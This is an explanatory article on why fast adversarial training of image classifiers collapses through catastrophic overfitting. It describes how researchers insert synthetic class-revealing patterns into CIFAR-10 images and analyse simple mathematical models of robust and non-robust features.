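# Synthetic spurious features in training data as a way to study why adversarial training fails

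## Adversarial training, how it fails, and what a non-robust feature is

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small input changes designed to mislead them. During training, an algorithm alters each picture, within a fixed limit, to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns from the altered picture. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) calls it the most common defence against such attacks. It can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been gaining resistance for many passes through the data loses all of it within one or two.

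Researchers can study why adversarial training fails by adding a synthetic pattern to every training image. The pattern reveals the image's label but has nothing to do with the object shown. They then make the pattern stronger or weaker and observe how this affects training.

### A minimum over weights, a maximum over perturbations

An ordinary classifier learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Networks trained this way are easy to fool. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting the photograph's pixels by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Researchers call an image altered this way an adversarial example.

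Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with label $y$, and $\delta$ is a perturbation, a small change to every pixel. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attack budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted perturbation that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training problem, which is to find weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels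 on a scale of 255.

If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation of that image can fool the network. Computing this loss, the inner maximum, exactly is NP-hard for deep networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Every practical version of adversarial training therefore approximates it with an attack, and the choice of attack matters a great deal.

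### One step or many

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It runs the image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient $g$, which records how fast the loss would rise with each pixel value. FGSM throws away the size of each entry, keeps its sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

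$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

FGSM is the best possible attack if the loss is linear around the image. The rise in the loss is then the sum of $\delta_i g_i$ over all pixel values. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise each separately by setting $\delta_i$ to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to match the sign of $g_i$. The total rise is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 the loss rises by about 96 times the average absolute gradient. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, but for a deep network it relies on the loss being close to linear within the range that $\varepsilon$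 allows.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) assumes less about the shape of the loss surface. It starts from the image itself or from a random point within the budget, and takes a small step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient. If any pixel has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, PGD clips it back to the limit. It then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats, so its path can follow a curved loss surface. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it doesn't prove that PGD finds the true maximum.

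PGD training with $N$ steps takes roughly $N$ times as long as ordinary training, whereas a pass of FGSM training takes about as long as two ordinary passes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, applied the same speed-ups to both methods on CIFAR-10. Seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 for FGSM.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unperturbed test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on the attack used. A weak attack makes the network seem more robust than it is. The worst case is gradient masking, in which an attack that follows the gradients fails to find adversarial examples that still exist.

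Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 classifier whose output scores were so large that, after rounding, nearly every entry of its gradient was zero. This left PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

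Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by over 10%. It has since become a standard check, but plain PGD is usually enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting.

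### The collapse

Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets fitted those examples and showed no robustness to PGD. At small budgets the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to do a reasonable job. Many researchers took this to mean that FGSM training does not work. Wong and colleagues showed that it can, if each attack starts from a random point within the budget, and they gave the failure its name. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to 0%, even on the training images. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255:

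| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The network with the best clean accuracy in this table has no robustness. Someone who tracked only clean accuracy, or accuracy under the training attack, would think training was going well.

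Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been an excellent substitute for PGD.

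To see what had changed, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means that the loss is locally linear, and a value near 0 means that the gradient at the image is almost no guide to the gradient nearby. Within an epoch, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss surface had become highly curved, and FGSM's single step now passed over points that the network misclassified and landed on points that it classified correctly. Wong and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they found that successful PGD perturbations on a collapsed network tended to lie between the original image and the edge of the budget, a region that FGSM without a random start never visits.

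Gradient alignment may somewhat overstate how linear a network is, since it samples random directions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the surface bends because the perturbations lack variety, since FGSM without a random start moves nearly every pixel by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD perturbations to the same extreme values. Training worked just as well, with 50.64% robust accuracy against 50.48% for normal PGD, which is evidence against the variety explanation. They argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Consistent with this, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no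 random start did as well as the random-start version when both used early stopping.

That cannot be the whole answer either, because later work cited by Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* prevented the collapse while using larger perturbations. A random start only delays the collapse or raises the budget at which it occurs. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, with longer training, a random start moved the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

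In this early work, Andriushchenko and Flammarion came closest to finding a cause, in a toy network with a single layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, but they could not find such a filter in deep networks. The bending of the loss surface therefore explains why FGSM stops working, but not what causes the bending. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes a full understanding of the mechanism as elusive.

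Multi-step training fails in a different and slower way, called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6% by the end of PGD training. The network gets worse on test images under the same attack it trained on, while still improving on the training images. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a stronger attack reveals the failure even on the training images.

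### Robust, non-robust and spurious features

The data might explain the collapse if the attack alone does not. The vocabulary for discussing this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. For example, a feature could measure how furry the animal in an image looks.

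A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives even when an attacker perturbs every image in the most damaging permitted way:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but a permitted perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation.

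Suppose a network must tell dogs from cats while an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. Ear shape is a robust feature because turning floppy ears into pointed ones takes far larger changes. Suppose also that dogs' coats leave a fine texture in the photographs, raising some pixels by 2/255 and lowering others by as much, and that cats' coats leave the exact opposite. No person would notice, but a network could easily identify the animal by adding up the evidence from thousands of pixels. The texture is useful but non-robust, because an attacker can turn the dog texture into the cat texture by shifting each pixel by only 4/255, half the allowed change.

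A feature that comes from the animal itself is genuine. A spurious feature predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the object shown. If most of the dogs stand on lawns, the grass is a spurious feature, but a robust one, because changing each pixel by at most eight levels cannot hide a lawn. If the cat pictures were taken with a different camera that left a faint pattern of sensor noise, that pattern is both spurious and non-robust. Whether a feature is spurious depends on how it relates to the object, while whether it is robust depends on its size compared with the attack budget. A pattern that an experimenter adds to the images is always spurious, but it can be robust or non-robust depending on how strong the experimenter makes it.

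Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training is supposed to make non-robust features useless, because the attacker can alter them to mislead the network. Ilyas and colleagues used rebuilt datasets to show that standard image datasets contain useful non-robust features and that ordinary networks rely on them.

Some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. The formal definition is also looser than the intuition behind it, because a robust feature mixed with useless, easily perturbed noise can count as a useful non-robust feature.

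### Why watching is not enough

Given these definitions, the collapse may happen because the network drops robust features that are hard to learn in favour of easy non-robust ones. This would explain why clean accuracy rises while robust accuracy vanishes. Testing this on ordinary photographs would require knowing which features are robust and which are not, and nobody can list them for a real dataset. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this task "equivalent to actually solving the problem of adversarial robustness". Ilyas and colleagues could not edit the features of their images directly, so they filtered the images through a network that was already robust. Their robust dataset therefore contained whatever features that network used.

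Watching an ordinary run more closely does not help much either. When training collapses, accuracy under FGSM, accuracy under PGD and the curvature of the loss all change within an epoch or so, while the features in the photographs stay the same. Researchers cannot tell from this record which effects come from the non-robust features and which come from everything else that is going on. They therefore insert a feature of their own, whose exact form and size relative to the budget they know. They can then retrain the same network with the feature weaker, stronger or absent.

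## How a synthetic feature is designed and inserted

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use a very simple recipe. They pick one fixed pattern for each class and add it, faintly, to every image of that class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its label, $v(y)$ is the pattern for that label, and $\beta$ is the feature strength, which is the same for all classes. The largest entry of every pattern is 1, so adding a pattern changes no pixel value by more than $\beta$. Feature strength is therefore in the same units as the attack budget $\varepsilon$.

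### Cosine patterns

The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform represents a 32 × 32 picture as a weighted sum of 1,024 fixed wave patterns. The lowest-frequency pattern is flat, the next few are broad bands of light and dark, and the highest-frequency patterns are fine checkerboards. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give each class one of the low-frequency patterns.

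A cosine wave fades from light to dark, so most of its entries are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The synthetic feature keeps only the sign of each entry, so it consists of +1s and −1s. Scaling it by $\beta$ therefore changes every pixel value by exactly $\beta$, up or down, rather than by at most $\beta$.

Suppose the pattern for dogs is +1 on the left half of the image and −1 on the right half, and $\beta$ = 8/255. In a CIFAR-10 image, adding the scaled pattern raises the 1,536 pixel values on the left by eight brightness levels and lowers the 1,536 on the right by eight. A value of 120 becomes 128 on the left and 112 on the right. A person would still see a dog, but the left side of the picture would be slightly brighter. Every dog image in the training set gets the same change, while ship images might get a brighter top half.

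A very crude classifier can detect the pattern by multiplying each pixel value by the matching entry of the dog pattern and averaging the results. The inserted feature adds exactly 8 levels to that average. To make their patterns easy to learn, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose ones that are linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values can tell them apart. An attacker with a budget of 6/255 can reduce the feature's contribution from 8 levels to 2, which still indicates "dog". With a budget of 10/255, the attacker can reduce it to −2.

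The photograph also contributes to the average. If a window makes the right side of the original picture 30 levels brighter than the left, the photograph contributes −15. The total is then −7, and the crude classifier gets this dog wrong even without an attack. This overlap between the feature and the image's own content is the interaction. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues wanted this interaction, so they chose low frequencies, because natural photographs contain a lot of broad light and dark variation. The patterns are also easy to recognise by eye, which helps when checking whether an attacker's perturbation targets them.

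To find out what the overlap does, they also built a version of the data without it:

$$\tilde{x}^{\perp} = P_{\mathcal{V}^\perp}(x) + \beta\, v(y)$$

The operator $P_{\mathcal{V}^\perp}$ removes any part of the photograph that lies along the class patterns. In the dog example, it would even out the average brightness of the two halves before the pattern is added. The photograph then contributes zero to the crude classifier's average, and every dog scores +8. The objects stay in the pictures, so if training runs on the two versions differ, the overlap is the likely cause.

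The same method works when the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Each pattern then has Euclidean length 1. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, which is about the length of a perturbation that changes each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by 7/255 (√3,072 × 7/255 ≈ 1.52).

### Earlier datasets with one known direction

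The method grew out of work on ordinary training, much of it by the same first author. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied how the features in a dataset shape a network's decision boundary, the surface in input space where its predicted label changes. They began with data that had a single, known feature. Each example was a list of 100 numbers. One direction in this 100-dimensional space indicated the label, and the other 99 held random noise. They applied a random rotation so that the informative direction did not line up with any single number in the list.

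They trained a ten-layer network to 100% test accuracy and measured its margins. A margin is the length of the smallest change within chosen directions that flips the network's answer. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 within the 99 others combined. It was 102 within three random directions chosen to exclude the informative one entirely. The network's output therefore depended almost entirely on the one useful feature. When the three random directions were not chosen to exclude that feature, the margin fell to 27.9, because each direction overlapped with it slightly. An experimenter who doesn't know where the feature lies can therefore easily miss the contrast.

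The next dataset had two features and served a purpose similar to varying $\beta$. One feature was small but simple, since a single straight cut could separate the classes along it. The other was large, but the classes alternated in bands along it, so a network needed many cuts to use it. When the size of the simple feature was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it and learned the bands. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, and changing the random seed did not affect the result. So a small change in feature strength can change which feature a network learns, and accuracy on ordinary test data may not reveal the change.

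The same researchers also swapped the low and high frequencies of every image in real datasets and retrained the networks. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (large photographs), the small margins moved with the swapped content. The networks and training procedure were the same, so the data must have caused the move. The effect was less clear on CIFAR-10, where margins were already fairly even across frequencies.

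They then removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these filtered images became insensitive to high frequencies and lost only about 3% accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the original images scored only 27.45% on filtered test images, because it relied on fine detail that people barely notice.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, asked whether it matters which direction the feature lies in. They generated 32 × 32 grey images according to

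$$x = s\, y\, v + w$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1, $v$ is a pattern of length 1, $s$ is its size (they write $\varepsilon$, which here means the attack budget), and $w$ is random noise with no component along $v$. The feature is a perfect clue, since no noise ever touches it. They made one dataset for each wave pattern in a Fourier basis, a close relative of the cosine patterns, and trained several standard image networks on each.

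Logistic regression, a single weighted sum, solved every one of these tasks, but the deep networks did not. DenseNet, a very large network, fitted the training data almost perfectly in every case but did well on new images for only a few of the patterns. Pooling layers, which shrink an image by merging neighbouring values, caused much of this failure. If a layer keeps one value in four, it combines four frequencies into one, and the noise in three of them mixes with the clue in the fourth. Removing the pooling layers made performance roughly equal across frequencies.

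Each type of network therefore has preferred directions, which the paper calls neural anisotropy directions. To rank them without any training, the researchers initialised a network at random many times, computed the gradient of its output with respect to the image each time, and found the directions in which those gradients varied most.

They then put label-revealing patterns, which they called carriers, into every CIFAR-10 training image and tested on images without them. To insert a carrier, they replaced the image's content along one direction with +0.05 or −0.05 rather than adding to it, which removes overlap in the same way as the projection above. The two values let one direction mark two classes, so ten classes need five directions, which they took from two neighbouring places in the ranking and three colour channels. When the carriers were in the directions that ResNet-18 (a common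 mid-sized network) prefers most, the network had very low accuracy on unmarked test images because it had learned the carriers and little of the photographs' content. When the carriers were in its least preferred directions, it classified unmarked images almost perfectly.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the pattern spreads evenly over one colour channel, a carrier of size 0.05 changes each pixel by only about 0.4 brightness levels. Ordinary training can evidently learn a pattern far smaller than 8/255, provided that nothing in the image obscures it and the network is biased towards its direction. The same feature strength may therefore be weak for one pattern or network but not for another.

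### Other ways to mark an image

Besides low-frequency cosine patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested ten random patterns of +1s and −1s, one per class, with a new set for each of three training runs. These look like faint television static. They overlap with photographs much less than the cosine patterns do, because their positive and negative entries mostly cancel. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 130, the typical overlap is 130/√3,072, or about 2.3 levels, compared with the 15 levels in the window example. The random patterns also induced catastrophic overfitting, so the effect does not depend on low frequencies.

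Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, varied how often the feature appears. They took the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and added a row of 32 random values to one colour channel, in the upper half of the picture for cats and the lower half for dogs, so only the row's position reveals the class. A share $p$ of the training images carried the row, and none of the test images did. The values had a standard deviation of 25. If that is on the usual 255-level scale, about three quarters of them are too large for an attacker with a budget of 8/255 to cancel. But the Euclidean length of the whole row is about 0.55, less than a third of the length of a cosine pattern at 8/255. The feature's strength therefore depends on how the attacker's budget is defined.

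Shen and colleagues also found that shifting the row vertically by up to two pixels in each epoch improved accuracy on unmarked test images. This happened even when the cat rows stayed well above the dog rows, so position was still a reliable clue but had become harder to learn. The usual random crops and flips can also change an inserted feature and so affect how easily a model learns it. If the experimenter adds the earlier dog pattern and then mirrors half of the images, half of the dogs end up brighter on the right.

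Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, marked very few images, adding a small patch or a full-image noise pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of a single class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than one tenth. With their strongest noise pattern, marking only three training images out of 50,000 or more was enough to raise this count substantially. Networks generally learned full-image noise more easily than a small patch. Accuracy dropped significantly on marked test images but hardly changed on clean ones.

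Yang and colleagues use noise patterns with maximum values of 64, 128 or 255 levels, much larger than the perturbations typical of adversarial training. The values are never negative, so the patterns also brighten the image. Any pixel value that leaves the allowed range is clipped, which makes the feature weaker in bright areas than its nominal size. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use a formula without clipping, which keeps $\beta$ exact.

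Changing the brightness of each class's images, or blending a watermark into them, gives less control. If ten classes share a range of −8 to +8 brightness levels, they are less than two levels apart, so an attacker needs a change of less than one level to move an image from one class into the next. Photographs also naturally differ in brightness by far more than these gaps. A watermark blended in at 3% opacity changes dark and bright pixels by different amounts and slightly fades the photograph, so no single number gives its strength at every pixel.

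| Design | Change per pixel value | Training images marked | Overlap with the photograph | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine patterns (Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues) | exactly β | all | large, or zero after projection | marked, unmarked and mismatched |
| Random signs (same researchers) | exactly β | all | small | marked |
| Carriers (*Neural Anisotropy Directions*) | tiny, after replacing content | all | none | unmarked |
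| Pixel rows (Shen and colleagues) | random, about 25 levels, in one row | a share p | depends on the row | unmarked |
| Patches and noise (Yang and colleagues) | up to 255 levels | 1 to 5,000, from one class | present, with clipping | marked and unmarked |

Cosine patterns have two advantages for studying catastrophic overfitting. The feature always agrees with the label, so if a network ignores it, unreliability is not the reason. The feature's strength is also a single number that the experimenter can compare directly with $\varepsilon$. However, the design is less realistic, because natural features rarely predict the label perfectly or have the same size in every picture.

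### Test sets that reveal what the network uses

A network trained on marked images may classify a marked dog correctly because of the dog, the pattern, or both. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues distinguish these cases by testing the same network on several versions of the test data. The original set has no inserted patterns, and the inserted set has the same patterns as the training data. In the shuffled set, a fixed permutation reassigns the patterns among the classes, so every dog might carry the ship pattern and every ship the frog pattern. They also test the network on the patterns without the photographs.

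With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The expected results on unperturbed images are:

| What the network uses | Original | Inserted | Shuffled | Patterns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the photograph | high | the same | the same | about 10% |
| Only the pattern | about 10% | near 100% | near 0% | near 100% |
| Both | above 10% | highest | below original | in between |

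The shuffled set is the most informative. A network that has learned nothing about dogs should still label about one dog in ten correctly by chance. If its accuracy is close to zero, the misplaced pattern must be leading it to the wrong answer, because nothing else in the image could do so consistently.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed both pure cases in networks they trained with FGSM at a budget of 6/255. At a feature strength of 2/255, accuracy was the same on the original, inserted and shuffled sets, so the network was using the photographs. At 20/255, accuracy was almost perfect on the inserted set and close to 0% on the shuffled set.

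Mixed results are harder to interpret. If a network was trained only on marked images, low accuracy on the original set could mean either that it never learned what dogs look like, or that it did but makes errors when the pattern is missing. Images of the patterns alone differ even more from the training data. The shuffled images avoid part of this problem because each contains a photograph and a pattern of the usual strength, and only the pairing is new.

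Each set can also be tested with and without an attack. Accuracy without an attack shows which information the network uses, and accuracy under PGD shows whether that information is enough to withstand the attack.

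## What simple mathematical models predict

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues calculated how strong a pattern inserted into photographs must be for a simple classifier that uses only that pattern to withstand an attack. They also constructed a problem in which a simple rule classifies clean data perfectly, but robustness requires a much more complicated rule. A third model, from research on manipulated training data, shows how adversarial training can fail even when its attack always finds the worst permitted perturbation.

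### When the pattern is enough on its own

The model has two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and one pattern $u$ of Euclidean length 1. The experimenter adds $\beta u$ to each image in class $+1$ and subtracts it from each image in class $-1$, so an image $x$ becomes $\tilde{x} = x + \beta y u$. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by the matching entry of $u$, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total.

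The photograph contributes $u^\top x$ to this total. Let $\gamma$ be the largest size this contribution reaches anywhere in the dataset, so that $\gamma$ measures the interaction between the pattern and the photographs. Multiplying the total by the true label gives a score that is positive when the answer is right:

$$y\,u^\top \tilde{x} = \beta + y\,u^\top x \;\ge\; \beta - \gamma$$

The classifier is therefore right on every clean image if $\beta > \gamma$. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by pushing directly against the pattern, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon$. The classifier withstands every such attack if

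$$\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$$

(At exact equality, the worst image lands on the decision boundary.) If $\beta$ lies between $\gamma$ and $\gamma + \varepsilon$, the easy rule of using the pattern alone gives perfect clean accuracy, which is good enough for ordinary training. It is not good enough for adversarial training, because an attacker can still defeat it on some images.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove this for Euclidean budgets, but the argument carries over to per-pixel budgets. In the per-pixel version, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the classifier averages the products instead of adding them, like the crude dog detector described earlier. The inserted feature adds $\beta$ to the average, and the attacker can take away at most $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is now the largest average that any photograph contributes, the condition is again $\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$,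 with all three measured in brightness levels.

With $\beta$ = 8/255 and $\varepsilon$ = 6/255, the condition allows an interaction of only two levels. Suppose the left half of a dog photograph is five levels darker than the right half, while the dog pattern brightens the left. The photograph contributes −2.5, so the clean score is 5.5 and the classifier predicts "dog". Under attack, the score falls to −0.5, so the prediction changes. For the photograph with the bright window, which contributes −15, the pattern would need a strength of at least 21/255. In the version of the data without interaction, $\gamma$ is zero, so a strength of 8/255 is enough.

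Even the random patterns' typical overlap of 2.3 levels exceeds this allowance. If the overlaps follow a bell curve with this spread, about one image in five fails under attack, so the model predicts failures with random patterns as well as low-frequency ones.

With ten classes, the classifier has to compare the patterns in pairs. Only the pixels where two patterns differ affect the comparison, and there a change of one brightness level has the same effect whether it comes from the inserted feature or the attacker. Without interaction, the threshold is therefore still $\beta = \varepsilon$. With interaction, the photograph can interfere more, because it may resemble the wrong pattern as well as conflict with the right one. For patterns that differ in half of their entries, the condition becomes $\beta \ge \varepsilon + 2\gamma$ in the worst case.

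Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that below the threshold, robust classification must also use information from the original image. But their proof covers only one classifier, and another could use the same pattern with less interference. The dog pattern switches from +1 to −1 between the two middle columns of the image. A classifier that compares only these two columns still gains $\beta$ from the pattern and loses at most $\varepsilon$ to the attacker. Because neighbouring columns of a photograph usually have similar brightness, its $\gamma$ may be much smaller than that of a classifier that compares the two halves. A deep network could learn a rule like this. The condition is also a worst case over all images, and a few photographs that violate it would lower robust accuracy only slightly. It is therefore a rough guide to where problems should begin for a network, rather than an exact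 prediction. That point could be a little above $\beta = \varepsilon$ or well above it, depending on the interaction. In the image experiments, the collapse appears when $\beta$ is close to $\varepsilon$.

### A problem where robustness needs a harder rule

When the easy feature is not enough on its own, a robust classifier has to combine it with another feature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that this other feature can be arbitrarily more complicated than the easy one. Their proof uses parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in a list are 1, and 0 otherwise.

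Each example in their construction is a number $t$ followed by $p$ bits. Only $k$ of the bits matter, and the learner does not know which. The bits are random, and the label is a separate coin toss, so the parity of the $k$ bits alone says nothing about the label. The value of $t$ depends on both. It always gives the label away, but by a narrow margin when parity and label agree and by a wide margin when they disagree. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and the dividing line at zero, the ranges are:

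| Label | Parity | Range of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 to −0.4 |

The rule "answer 1 if $t$ is above zero" has perfect clean accuracy. An attacker who can shift $t$ by 0.2 can push every example in the first two rows across zero, so the rule's robust accuracy is 50%.

The robust classifier uses parity when $t$ is close to zero and the sign of $t$ otherwise. Suppose $t$ = 0.1 and the two relevant bits are 1 and 0, so the label is 1. The attacker moves $t$ to −0.1 and the bits to 0.8 and 0.2. Rounding restores the bits, so their parity is still 1, the correct answer. Now suppose $t$ = 0.5 and both bits are 1. Parity is 0, which is the wrong answer, but the attacker can only bring $t$ down to 0.3. This is far enough from zero for the classifier to use the sign of $t$, which gives the correct answer.

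The published proof has two errors. First, the formula for the classifier uses parity near the dividing line, as above, but a later paragraph assigns the two rules to the opposite regions, which cannot work because parity always disagrees with the label far from the line. Second, the formula switches rules at a distance of 1.125$\varepsilon$, or 0.225 in this example. An attacker can therefore move an example from $t$ = 0.41 to 0.21, where the classifier uses parity and gets the answer wrong. The proof doesn't cover this case because it checks the outer examples only for shifts of up to half the budget. At the full budget, about one example in sixteen fails. Switching at a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ fixes the argument, apart from a small error that shrinks as more data gives a better estimate of the dividing line.

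No linear classifier, meaning one that thresholds a weighted sum, can match this. With two relevant bits $a$ and $b$, the attacker can move every example in the first two rows to $t$ = 0, where only the bits distinguish the labels. The weighted sum there is $c + w_1 a + w_2 b$. A correct classifier needs this sum to be positive for the bits (1,0) and (0,1), and adding those two conditions gives $2c + w_1 + w_2 > 0$. It also needs the sum not to be positive for (0,0) and (1,1), which gives $2c + w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. These inequalities contradict each other, so the classifier is wrong for at least one of the four combinations. Each combination accounts for a quarter of the inner examples, so under attack every linear classifier fails on at least one eighth of all the data.

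For two bits, parity equals $a + b - 2ab$, a polynomial of degree 2. For $k$ bits, the degree is at least $k$. The data's designer can therefore make the robust rule as non-linear as they like, while the rule for clean accuracy remains a single threshold on $t$. The robust rule is also learnable from a reasonable amount of data. The learner estimates the dividing line and keeps the examples close to it, where parity and label agree. It then finds the relevant bits by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations.

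Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues offer the theorem as support for their conjecture that networks become more curved because robustness forces them to combine easy and hard features. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them, and networks do not learn by Gaussian elimination. The non-linearity in the theorem also differs from the curvature that breaks FGSM. FGSM fails when the loss curves within the perturbation budget around an example. The parity classifier is highly non-linear over the whole input space, but its output is constant within that budget.

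### When a perfect attack is not enough

Neither construction so far changes the features that the data already contains. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, study what happens when someone slightly strengthens or weakens all of them. They use a model based on one by Tsipras and colleagues, in which each example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

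$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2)$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature has mean $y$, and each weak feature has mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is positive and much smaller than 1. Each feature has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose $\eta$ = 0.01, $\sigma$ = 1/3 and $d = 3/\eta^2$ = 30,000. One weak feature is almost useless because its standard deviation is about 33 times its mean, but all 30,000 together are better evidence than the strong feature. The best classifier for clean data gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of $\eta$. Its weighted sum, signed so that positive values are correct, has a mean of $1 + d\eta^2$ = 4 and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1 + d\eta^2}$ = 2/3. The mean is six standard deviations above zero, so the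 classifier makes about one error in a billion examples.

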